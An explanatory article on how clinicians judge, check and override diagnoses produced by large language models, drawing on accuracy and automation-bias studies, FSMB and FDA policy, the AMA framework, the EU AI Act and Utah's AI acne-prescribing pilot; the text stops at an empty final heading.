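# How clinicians check AI-generated diagnoses, override them and escalate disagreements

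## AI-generated diagnoses and the clinician's duty to check them

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a specific patient, such as a possible diagnosis or a next step like a scan or a drug. Hospitals have used it in some form for decades. The newer kind runs on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. LLMs produce an answer word by word and may answer the same question differently each time. They can read a whole case written in ordinary prose and return a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph can be just as well written when the diagnosis is wrong.

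In the United States, professional rules leave it to the clinician to judge whether an AI system's output is sound. This output is the diagnosis, list of possible diagnoses or recommended next step that the system gives for one patient.

### How a language model produces a diagnosis

The model works from whatever a person or another program puts into it. This may be a typed question, such as what a doctor should consider when a 58-year-old woman has had three days of breathlessness and one swollen calf. It may also be notes, blood results and a medication list from the hospital record. Many current models also accept photographs and scans.

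The model uses this input and any words it has already written to calculate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. It adds a likely word and repeats the calculation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains that the probabilities come from parameters adjusted during training on enormous collections of text. In many textbooks and case reports, the words "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) appear soon after a description of breathlessness and a swollen calf, so the model gives those words a high probability. If the doctor asks for five possibilities in order, the same process produces a numbered list, which clinicians call a differential diagnosis. Many current systems first write out lengthy intermediate reasoning, or search the medical literature and add what they find to the input, but they still write the final answer word by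 word.

This method can be very accurate on written case descriptions. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the correct final diagnosis in 96.7% of cases in English and 89.7% in Polish, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written cases are tidier than real patients, though, and some harder tests use messier material. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three inexpensive general-purpose models on phone photographs that 78 people had taken of their own skin. Each model returned up to three ranked diagnoses, with a confidence rating and a short rationale for each. Three dermatologists had already labelled every case, so the researchers could score the model and one dermatologist against the other two.

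The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, put the two dermatologists' joint favourite at the top of its list 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the held-out dermatologist. On a looser measure, whether anything on the list matched anything either colleague had listed, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and Gemini 68.4%. These figures measure agreement between experts on difficult photographs, with no biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, and the dermatologist's low scores are as informative as the model's. When the researchers added the patient's age, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted, Gemini's agreement fell on all four of their measures while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose on all four, so a clinician can't assume that giving a model more information will improve its answer.

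### Why fluent text is weak evidence

When a human colleague's explanation is halting or muddled, that is a hint that something is wrong. An LLM's prose gives much less of a hint, because an LLM can write just as smoothly when the diagnosis is false. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a study of models explaining scan reports to patients, GPT-4o mini correctly defined an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) in one case. In another, it wrote that the report gave no details of the aneurysm's position, although the report described it explicitly. In a further case, about an injured patient, the expert reviewers at first disagreed over whether the model's explanation was accurate. They unanimously rated it inaccurate only after an audit found that it had left out a safety-critical fact.

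Unlike a tool that gives only a score, an LLM can also give reasons for a suggested diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* counts this as a key strength because physicians can inspect the reasons. But the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the model generates the explanation too. The explanation is therefore not necessarily a true record of how the model reached its conclusion, and physicians would do best to read it as an argument to test.

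Asking a model how confident it is gives clinicians only limited help in checking its diagnosis. Dolphin and Knowles found the confidence ratings too high and essentially unrelated to case difficulty. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% correctly and stated slightly lower confidence. It was the only model whose confidence came close to matching its accuracy. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence.

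Even a model that is well calibrated on average can be poorly calibrated for a particular kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was right every time in most conditions, typically with a stated confidence of 75% to 85%. Where signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its average confidence was still 72.8%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but if the pattern holds, a clinician who sees a stated confidence of about 75% cannot tell from that number whether the diagnosis is almost certainly right or has only about an even chance of being right.

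Older single-purpose tools are easier to check than LLMs. They take a fixed set of inputs and return one score for one question, so a hospital can compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is the usual example of one that performed poorly. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test at a large academic hospital, in which the tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would score the septic patient higher only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those few figures were enough to show that the tool was poor, but no comparable set covers everything an LLM does, because it answers any question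 on any disease in free text.

### How an output reaches the clinician

The simplest way for a clinician to get an AI-generated diagnosis is to ask a chatbot. The chatbot bases its answer on the summary the clinician types, so if the clinician forgets to mention that the patient takes a blood thinner, the answer will probably not account for it.

A tool inside the electronic record draws directly on the notes and results and may display a suggestion unprompted. The record gives it more information than a typed summary would, including any mistakes already there. Abdelqader and colleagues note that hospitals sometimes embed these tools so deeply in daily work that clinicians cannot opt out.

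A model may draft the report on a scan for a radiologist to correct and sign. The signed report may look like any other, and the ward doctor who acts on it may not know that software wrote the first version.

Some patients arrive with a diagnosis from a consumer chatbot. The clinician usually has neither the question the patient typed nor the full answer, and often doesn't know that a chatbot was involved, so the practical answer is to ask. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, surveyed physicians in January and February 2026. About 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% said that no patient had ever mentioned it.

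The same survey, published as the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), is the best first-hand source on how many physicians use AI themselves. Its headline figure is 81%, and people often repeat that as the share of doctors who use AI. It is really the sum of two groups: 72% who had at least one AI application in their practice, and 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The 72% is up from 48% in 2024. Much of it is paperwork or reading:

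| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Summaries of the patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The 17% probably understates how many physicians get diagnostic help from AI. A doctor who reads an AI summary of the research to choose between two diagnoses relies on AI in much the same way. An AI chart summary that omits an old clot can also influence a diagnosis without naming one. The figures are also self-reported, from volunteers, and most of a year old.

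### Sensitivity, specificity and pre-test probability

Judging any output takes a little arithmetic. Suppose a tool looks for one thing only, a clot in the lung, in 1,000 breathless patients, of whom 100 really have one. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags a clot | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Tool clears the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
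| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has the disease before anyone sees the test result, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

When the tool flags a clot, the doctor wants to know how likely it is that the patient has one. Of the 270 flagged patients, 90 have a clot, so the probability is 33%. The other two-thirds of flags are false alarms, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity both sound respectable. Of the 730 patients the tool clears, 10 (1.4%) still have a clot.

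In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have a clot, the same tool flags 9 of those 10 and 198 of the 990 without one, so a flagged patient has a 4% chance of having a clot. The chance is lower here because fewer of the patients have clots. Abdelqader and colleagues warn more generally that when a disease is rare, even a tool that is very good at telling sick patients from healthy ones can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm.

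LLMs complicate this because they give a list of diagnoses, while the simple tool gives a flag. Someone has to decide whether a clot counts as flagged only when it is first on the list or when it appears anywhere on it. Counting every place catches more true clots but raises more false alarms, and so does asking for a longer list. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for poisoned patients, observed that GPT-5.1 tended to put the correct diagnosis somewhere in the list but not first, so a clinician who read only the top line would often miss it.

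The probability that the model assigns to the word "embolism" measures how well the word fits the text, so it can't replace any figure in the table. In the title of a paper cited in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), Gao and colleagues state that next-word probability is not pre-test probability.

### Who is responsible

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline physicians. Their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), cannot discipline physicians itself, but it writes policy for the boards to follow. Its AI policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm that results.

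Under the policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why. Once the tool has produced an output, the physician cannot ignore it. If the software is too complex for anyone to trace, the physician must still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer and explain why following or rejecting that answer met the standard of care.

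One reason the weight falls on the physician is jurisdictional. Boards have authority over the people they license and none over the tools, as the policy itself acknowledges. (Nurses answer to separate nursing boards.)

The FSMB's position has not changed since, though it is under review. Its *Public Policy Compendium*, which includes policies from as recently as May 2026, still lists the 2024 document as its AI policy. That same month, the federation set up a workgroup to reassess the policy, with particular attention to AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The workgroup's report should reach the FSMB's House of Delegates in April 2027, according to a timetable that the federation's lawyer, Sherman (2026), showed to regulators in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*.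 Sherman thinks, though this is not official policy, that boards can handle decision support with their existing rules because a credentialed human remains "on the hook". The existing analysis starts to become harder to apply when software acts without a person reviewing each step.

The 2024 position has drawn two serious objections. Ashoo objects that it assumes physicians can catch an AI's mistakes, which they may be unable to do. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, suggest that doctors often let AI errors through. And a doctor who reconstructs the whole argument behind an answer to verify it saves little work by using the AI. Abdelqader and colleagues object that clinicians are held responsible for something they don't control. Vendors disclaim liability in their terms of service, and the clinician who signs the order typically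 can't see how the model works.

The AMA has moved somewhat towards that second view. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarizes the association's October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions. The framework would divide accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. It is not binding, so for now a physician facing a medical board should expect the board to apply the 2024 standard.

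### The order of the work

In the earlier example of the woman with the swollen calf, the model's first suggestion might be pneumonia. The hospital and the doctor should decide how closely to check the output before anyone reads it. A missed clot can kill, so this kind of answer needs close checking. The doctor then records an assessment, called an independent opinion, before reading the model's output.

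To check the model's text, the doctor compares it with the patient's record, any sources it cites, and her other illnesses, medicines and circumstances. The doctor also considers whether the tool works for patients like her. Here the doctor suspects a clot, but the model has put pneumonia first. A disagreement like this, which could change her care, is called a discrepancy. The doctor has to decide whether to accept the output, investigate further, or override it by recording a decision not to follow it.

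A doctor who can't resolve the disagreement alone escalates it to someone with more expertise or authority. If the tool looks faulty, the doctor reports it to the body responsible for it. In a hospital, this is usually an AI governance committee, which approves and monitors AI tools and can suspend them. The hospital later audits its cases, perhaps including this one, and counts how many of the wrong AI outputs its clinicians caught.

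## Deciding how closely an output must be checked

Clinicians don't have time to check every AI output thoroughly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a doctor sees 25 patients a day, gets one output for each, and needs eight minutes to check one thoroughly. Checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes. If the doctor spent eight minutes on each of the five most dangerous outputs and one minute on each of the other 20, checking would take an hour. A doctor who tries to check all 25 equally will probably skim them all, including any that missed a clot.

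Someone therefore has to choose which outputs get the eight-minute check. It is best to choose before reading them, because a persuasive output can make a close check seem unnecessary.

How closely a clinician should check an output depends most on the harm a wrong answer could do. The wrong cream for a mild rash may mean another week of itching, while a missed clot can kill. It also depends on whether the clinician can reverse the next step. A doctor can cancel a blood test or stop a tablet, but can't undo an operation or recover the hours lost by sending a stroke patient home.

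If a tool only lists possible diagnoses, a person can catch an error before it affects the patient, but if the tool places orders itself, people may find the error only afterwards. How closely an output must be checked also depends on how the tool was tested, because good results in adults at one hospital are weak evidence about children or pregnant women at another.

Urgent decisions are often dangerous ones, so a doctor treating a possible stroke may have little time to check an output that needs close checking. Lack of time does not justify a lighter check when an error would be dangerous. The doctor should follow the usual emergency protocol and treat the AI's suggestion as, at most, a reminder of something to rule out.

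The table uses these factors to define three levels of checking. It is an example that a hospital's AI governance committee would have to adapt to the hospital's own tools and patients.

| Level | Example | Checks before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The model suggests hydrocortisone cream for an adult with a mild poison ivy rash | Compare the output with the patient's skin and history; check allergies and current medicines; tell the patient when to come back |
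| Standard | The model ranks causes of three months of tiredness and suggests blood tests | Record an independent opinion first; check the output's facts against the record; open any source the decision depends on; look for omissions |
| Close | The model puts pneumonia ahead of a clot in the breathless woman with a swollen calf | Do all the standard checks; go through her other illnesses, medicines and circumstances; find out whether anyone has tested the tool on such patients; test for the dangerous alternative before sending her home; call a senior colleague if a discrepancy remains |

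The starting level of checking depends on how much harm a wrong output could cause. An output then moves up a level if the next step is hard to reverse, if the tool acts without approval, or if nobody has tested the tool on similar patients. For example, a suggestion to use a cream would move from light to standard checking if the patient were a baby and the developer had tested the tool only on adults.

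### Independent review in US device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but in 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, finalized in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

The software must meet four criteria to qualify, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, gives in full. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published studies. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Under Criterion 4, it must also be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely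 primarily on the recommendation itself.

To meet Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose, the patients it is for and the information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the tool, with enough detail about the data for a professional to judge whether the data represent local patients. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing information.

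In one of FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the professional can't tell which facts it took from the record, how varied the training cases were, or which variables influenced the recommendation. An LLM's well-written rationale wouldn't meet that standard on its own.

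Urgency can also bring software under regulation. FDA holds that a tool for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people must act fast. Its examples come in useful pairs:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
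| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

FDA also classifies an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a medical device. But it has not given a general definition of when a decision becomes time-critical, as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

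A tool that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can be exempt from the FDA's medical device rules if it meets the other conditions. A tool that gives a single diagnosis can also be exempt when the alternatives are highly improbable. A model that ranks the causes of long-standing tiredness could therefore reach a clinic without FDA review, leaving the hospital and the doctor to check its output.

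### Whether busy clinicians can do it

A developer can satisfy Criterion 4 by making independent review possible, without showing that any doctor does it. In its examples of acceptable tools, FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. The objection is that this legal assumption fails for a doctor with 25 patients. FDA accepts this objection for emergencies, but a routine decision in a crowded clinic may get no more time than an urgent one. Ashoo's objection that full verification cancels out the work saved also applies.

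Some lawyers criticize FDA from the opposite direction. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. One article is weak support, but later experiments with doctors also suggest that reviewers miss AI errors.

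The best defence of Criterion 4 is that it is meant to sort products, not to certify that somebody has checked an output. It also gives developers a reason to disclose what data the tool used and how they tested it. Without knowing this, even a doctor with plenty of time couldn't review an output properly. Hospitals can make the assumption more realistic by reserving close checks for a few outputs and giving staff time to do them.

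This defence works legally, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor had no time to check the output. If a hospital adopts a tool that the FDA doesn't regulate and gives doctors no time to check its output, there may be no meaningful review.

### Grading tools by consequence and autonomy

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, is a discussion paper. The agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change to how FDA regulates these devices. The head of FDA's digital health center told the news outlet STAT that formal guidance is the eventual goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

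The paper proposes grading each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, rising from giving information to steering the user towards an action, then acting under supervision, then acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Among actions that software takes alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

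FDA does not consider an output less directive because it adds "talk to your doctor." The agency would count too much caution as an error, as well as too little, so a tool that sends everyone to the emergency department would score badly.

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, manufacturers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers will have no common standard. It also fears that if the boundaries are sharp, a small difference in description will bring a much heavier burden, and companies will design devices with the boundary in mind instead of the risk.

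FDA suggests that tools for patients may deserve a higher risk grade because patients can't check the output. The Chamber would instead consider how the output actually leads to treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. That argument is reasonable when the patient will only discuss the information at a later visit, but it fails if the patient acts on it before then.

The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight. People also disagree about when developers should produce their evidence. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors this because a study before launch covers only one version of a model. But clinicians would then be working with less-tested tools, so their checks would matter more in the first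 months.

The FDA's discussion paper also doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how much testing each part of the grid would require, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A hospital can use the two scales now, but it will have to choose the checks itself.

### The AMA framework and Article 14

The AMA's framework of October 13, 2026 is for people who put AI into practice. It covers agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Kallur quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance."

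Under the framework, clinicians first identify the task, the patients and the setting. They then examine the evidence, more rigorously where failure would do more harm, and define what the AI may do and who must oversee it. Finally, they assign responsibility. The AMA wants clinicians to revisit the evidence and the permissions regularly, so they can narrow or widen what a tool is allowed to do. The framework doesn't specify how many successful cases would justify less oversight.

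Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be designed for human oversight. These include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body, as much diagnostic software does. Developers must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

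Under the 2024 Act, Article 14 was to apply to these medical devices from August 2, 2027, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move the date to August 2, 2028. Like Criterion 4, Article 14 mainly concerns what the product lets its users do. A hospital still has to give a competent person the time and authority to use those controls.

### Loosening review in Utah

Utah is giving one AI tool more freedom in stages. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the software picks a treatment. The state set aside its rule that only a licensed person may prescribe, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

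The pilot starts with eight low-risk creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that only adults with mild to moderate acne qualify, and that exclusions include pregnancy and a weakened immune system. If the AI's confidence is too low, it refers the patient to a physician.

In Utah's AI acne prescribing program, a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check only a sample, though reports differ on how often. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly samples, while HealthDay reports monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions.

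For the first 100 patients, a reviewer can stop a wrong prescription, but after that the reviewer can only find it when the patient may already have the medication. That is tolerable for a gel that a patient can stop using, but it would be a poor design for a drug that could cause lasting harm with one dose.

If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, they could rule out an error rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%. A tool with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of making no errors in *n* independent cases. For a 3% error rate and 100 cases, that chance is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 4.8%, which is just under the 5% threshold statisticians commonly use to rule out a rate. For a 1% error rate, it is 37%.

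The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Cases checked, with no errors | Error rate ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

An error rate of 3% would mean 30 errors per 1,000 patients. That may be acceptable if the errors are wrong prescriptions for acne cream, but not if they are missed blood clots.

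The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 100 cases rules out only an error rate above about 6%. The result is weak evidence about different patients, and it may not hold after the company updates the model. Sampling has the same limits. If the AI wrote 300 prescriptions in a month and physicians checked 10% of them, finding no errors in those 30 would still leave an error rate of nearly 10% possible. Combining several months of samples would give a more precise estimate, provided the tool stayed the same.

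An earlier Utah pilot, for renewing existing prescriptions, had a stricter first stage. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in those 250 would rule out an error rate above about 1.2% for that class. Renewing a prescription seems easier, since a doctor has already chosen the drug, but some of those drugs could do more harm than an acne cream.

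Nolla's reviewers will probably disagree with the AI at least once in the first 100 cases. The company reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the true figure were exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be under 2%. Some disagreements will be about which of two suitable creams to prescribe, and others could be real mistakes. A hospital that copies this design should decide before the first case what counts as an error and how many errors would stop it from loosening the review.

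## Forming an independent opinion before relying on the AI

Before opening the AI output, the clinician writes down the most likely diagnosis, the dangerous alternatives and a rough level of confidence. The clinician then reads the output and notes what it changed. For the woman with breathlessness and a swollen calf, the whole record could be this short:

| | Before reading the output | After reading it |
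|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis | Clot in the lung | Clot in the lung |
| Dangerous alternatives | Heart attack, heart failure | Heart attack, heart failure, severe pneumonia |
| Confidence in the leading diagnosis | About 60% | About 50% |
| Next step | Scan of the lung arteries today | The same scan, plus blood tests for infection |

Here the model put pneumonia first, so the doctor added a test but kept the scan. A doctor who read "pneumonia" before thinking about the case might have prescribed antibiotics and never considered a clot. If the final diagnosis turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can use the first column to see whether the doctor started with the mistake or picked it up from the model.

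### How automation bias works

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from an automated system, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring work with automated systems that didn't use AI. Some people miss the signs of an error, and others assume the system's judgment is better than their own.

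Checking advice also takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had a lot to think about at once, as doctors on a busy ward usually do.

Writing an opinion first helps with this because the doctor thinks the case through before seeing the AI's advice. It doesn't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. Agreement between the doctor and the AI is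 therefore a poor reason to skip the other checks on a dangerous case.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

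Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, so a fair number may never have read the bad advice. The averages also include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in diagnostic reasoning on the other three was about 23 points.

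No group in the trial worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap was harm from wrong advice and how much was the missing benefit of right advice. Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment is more direct evidence of harm. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in that experiment, and that visual explanations of the AI's answers did not remove the effect.

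A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI hasn't necessarily copied it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases both with and without AI. The AI showed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final answer matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist also got the case wrong without AI, which leaves 12 where the pathologist was right without AI but wrong with it.

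Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found something similar in Spain. Thirteen family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI displaying suggestions as they talked. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same answer 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. The difference may be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the agreement would have happened anyway. (The company that makes the tool is among the authors' affiliations.)

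Evidence from real consultations is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few doctors who each followed one bad suggestion.

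Clinicians should write down how confident they are in their diagnosis before reading the AI's output, because their confidence afterwards is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. They were somewhat more confident with the tool, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence was not related to whether the tool was right.

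### Opinion first or AI first

Early trials mostly tested whether access to a chatbot helped at all. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases and found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores compared with using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians. One suggested explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it.

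In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with a customized GPT-4 system that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and criticized both. They randomized 70 US physicians into two groups. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. Two graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

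| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is apparently the median. Both groups of physicians did significantly better with the AI than with conventional resources, and the AI alone did not differ significantly from them. The three-point gap between reading the AI first and reading it second wasn't significant either, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Reading the AI first was significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

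This is evidence against requiring clinicians to form their own opinion first in every setting. But the AI was usually right on these cases, so physicians influenced by its answer early on were mostly led to a good one. The trial included no deliberate AI errors. Physicians in the second-opinion group also pasted their own answers into the AI, so its opinion was no longer independent of theirs.

The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so part of the group's improvement could come from taking another look at the case. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

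An older experiment better isolates the effect of order. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI was an image classifier that never received the radiologists' answers. Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their answers, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

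Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice can protect a doctor from bad advice, but it can also lead them to ignore some good advice. How much good advice doctors ignore seems to vary. Clinicians in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to stick to their first list of diagnoses. But in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians readily changed their answers about a patient with chest pain after reading GPT-4's advice. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

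*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what physicians do after committing to their own answer. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, read an LLM's answers with their sources, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The LLM's errors were much more likely to mislead them when they thought a citation supported the error.

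Physicians switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of decisions where they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 35.4% of decisions where the model was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the model's advice would do more harm than good once the second situation became more than about 1.8 times as common as the first (64.3 ÷ 35.4). The second situation was far less common in this study (48 decisions against 171), but a worse model or better physicians could reverse that. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show what difference forming an opinion first made.

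Having doctors form an opinion before they see the AI's diagnosis makes more sense where a missed error would be dangerous. A doctor then has a chance to consider a blood clot, for example, before seeing the model's suggestion of pneumonia, and if the two diagnoses differ, someone can investigate the disagreement. The order hardly matters for a mild rash. If average accuracy were the only concern, a hospital with a very good model could defend letting doctors read the AI's diagnosis first.

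### How a doctor's opinion steers the model

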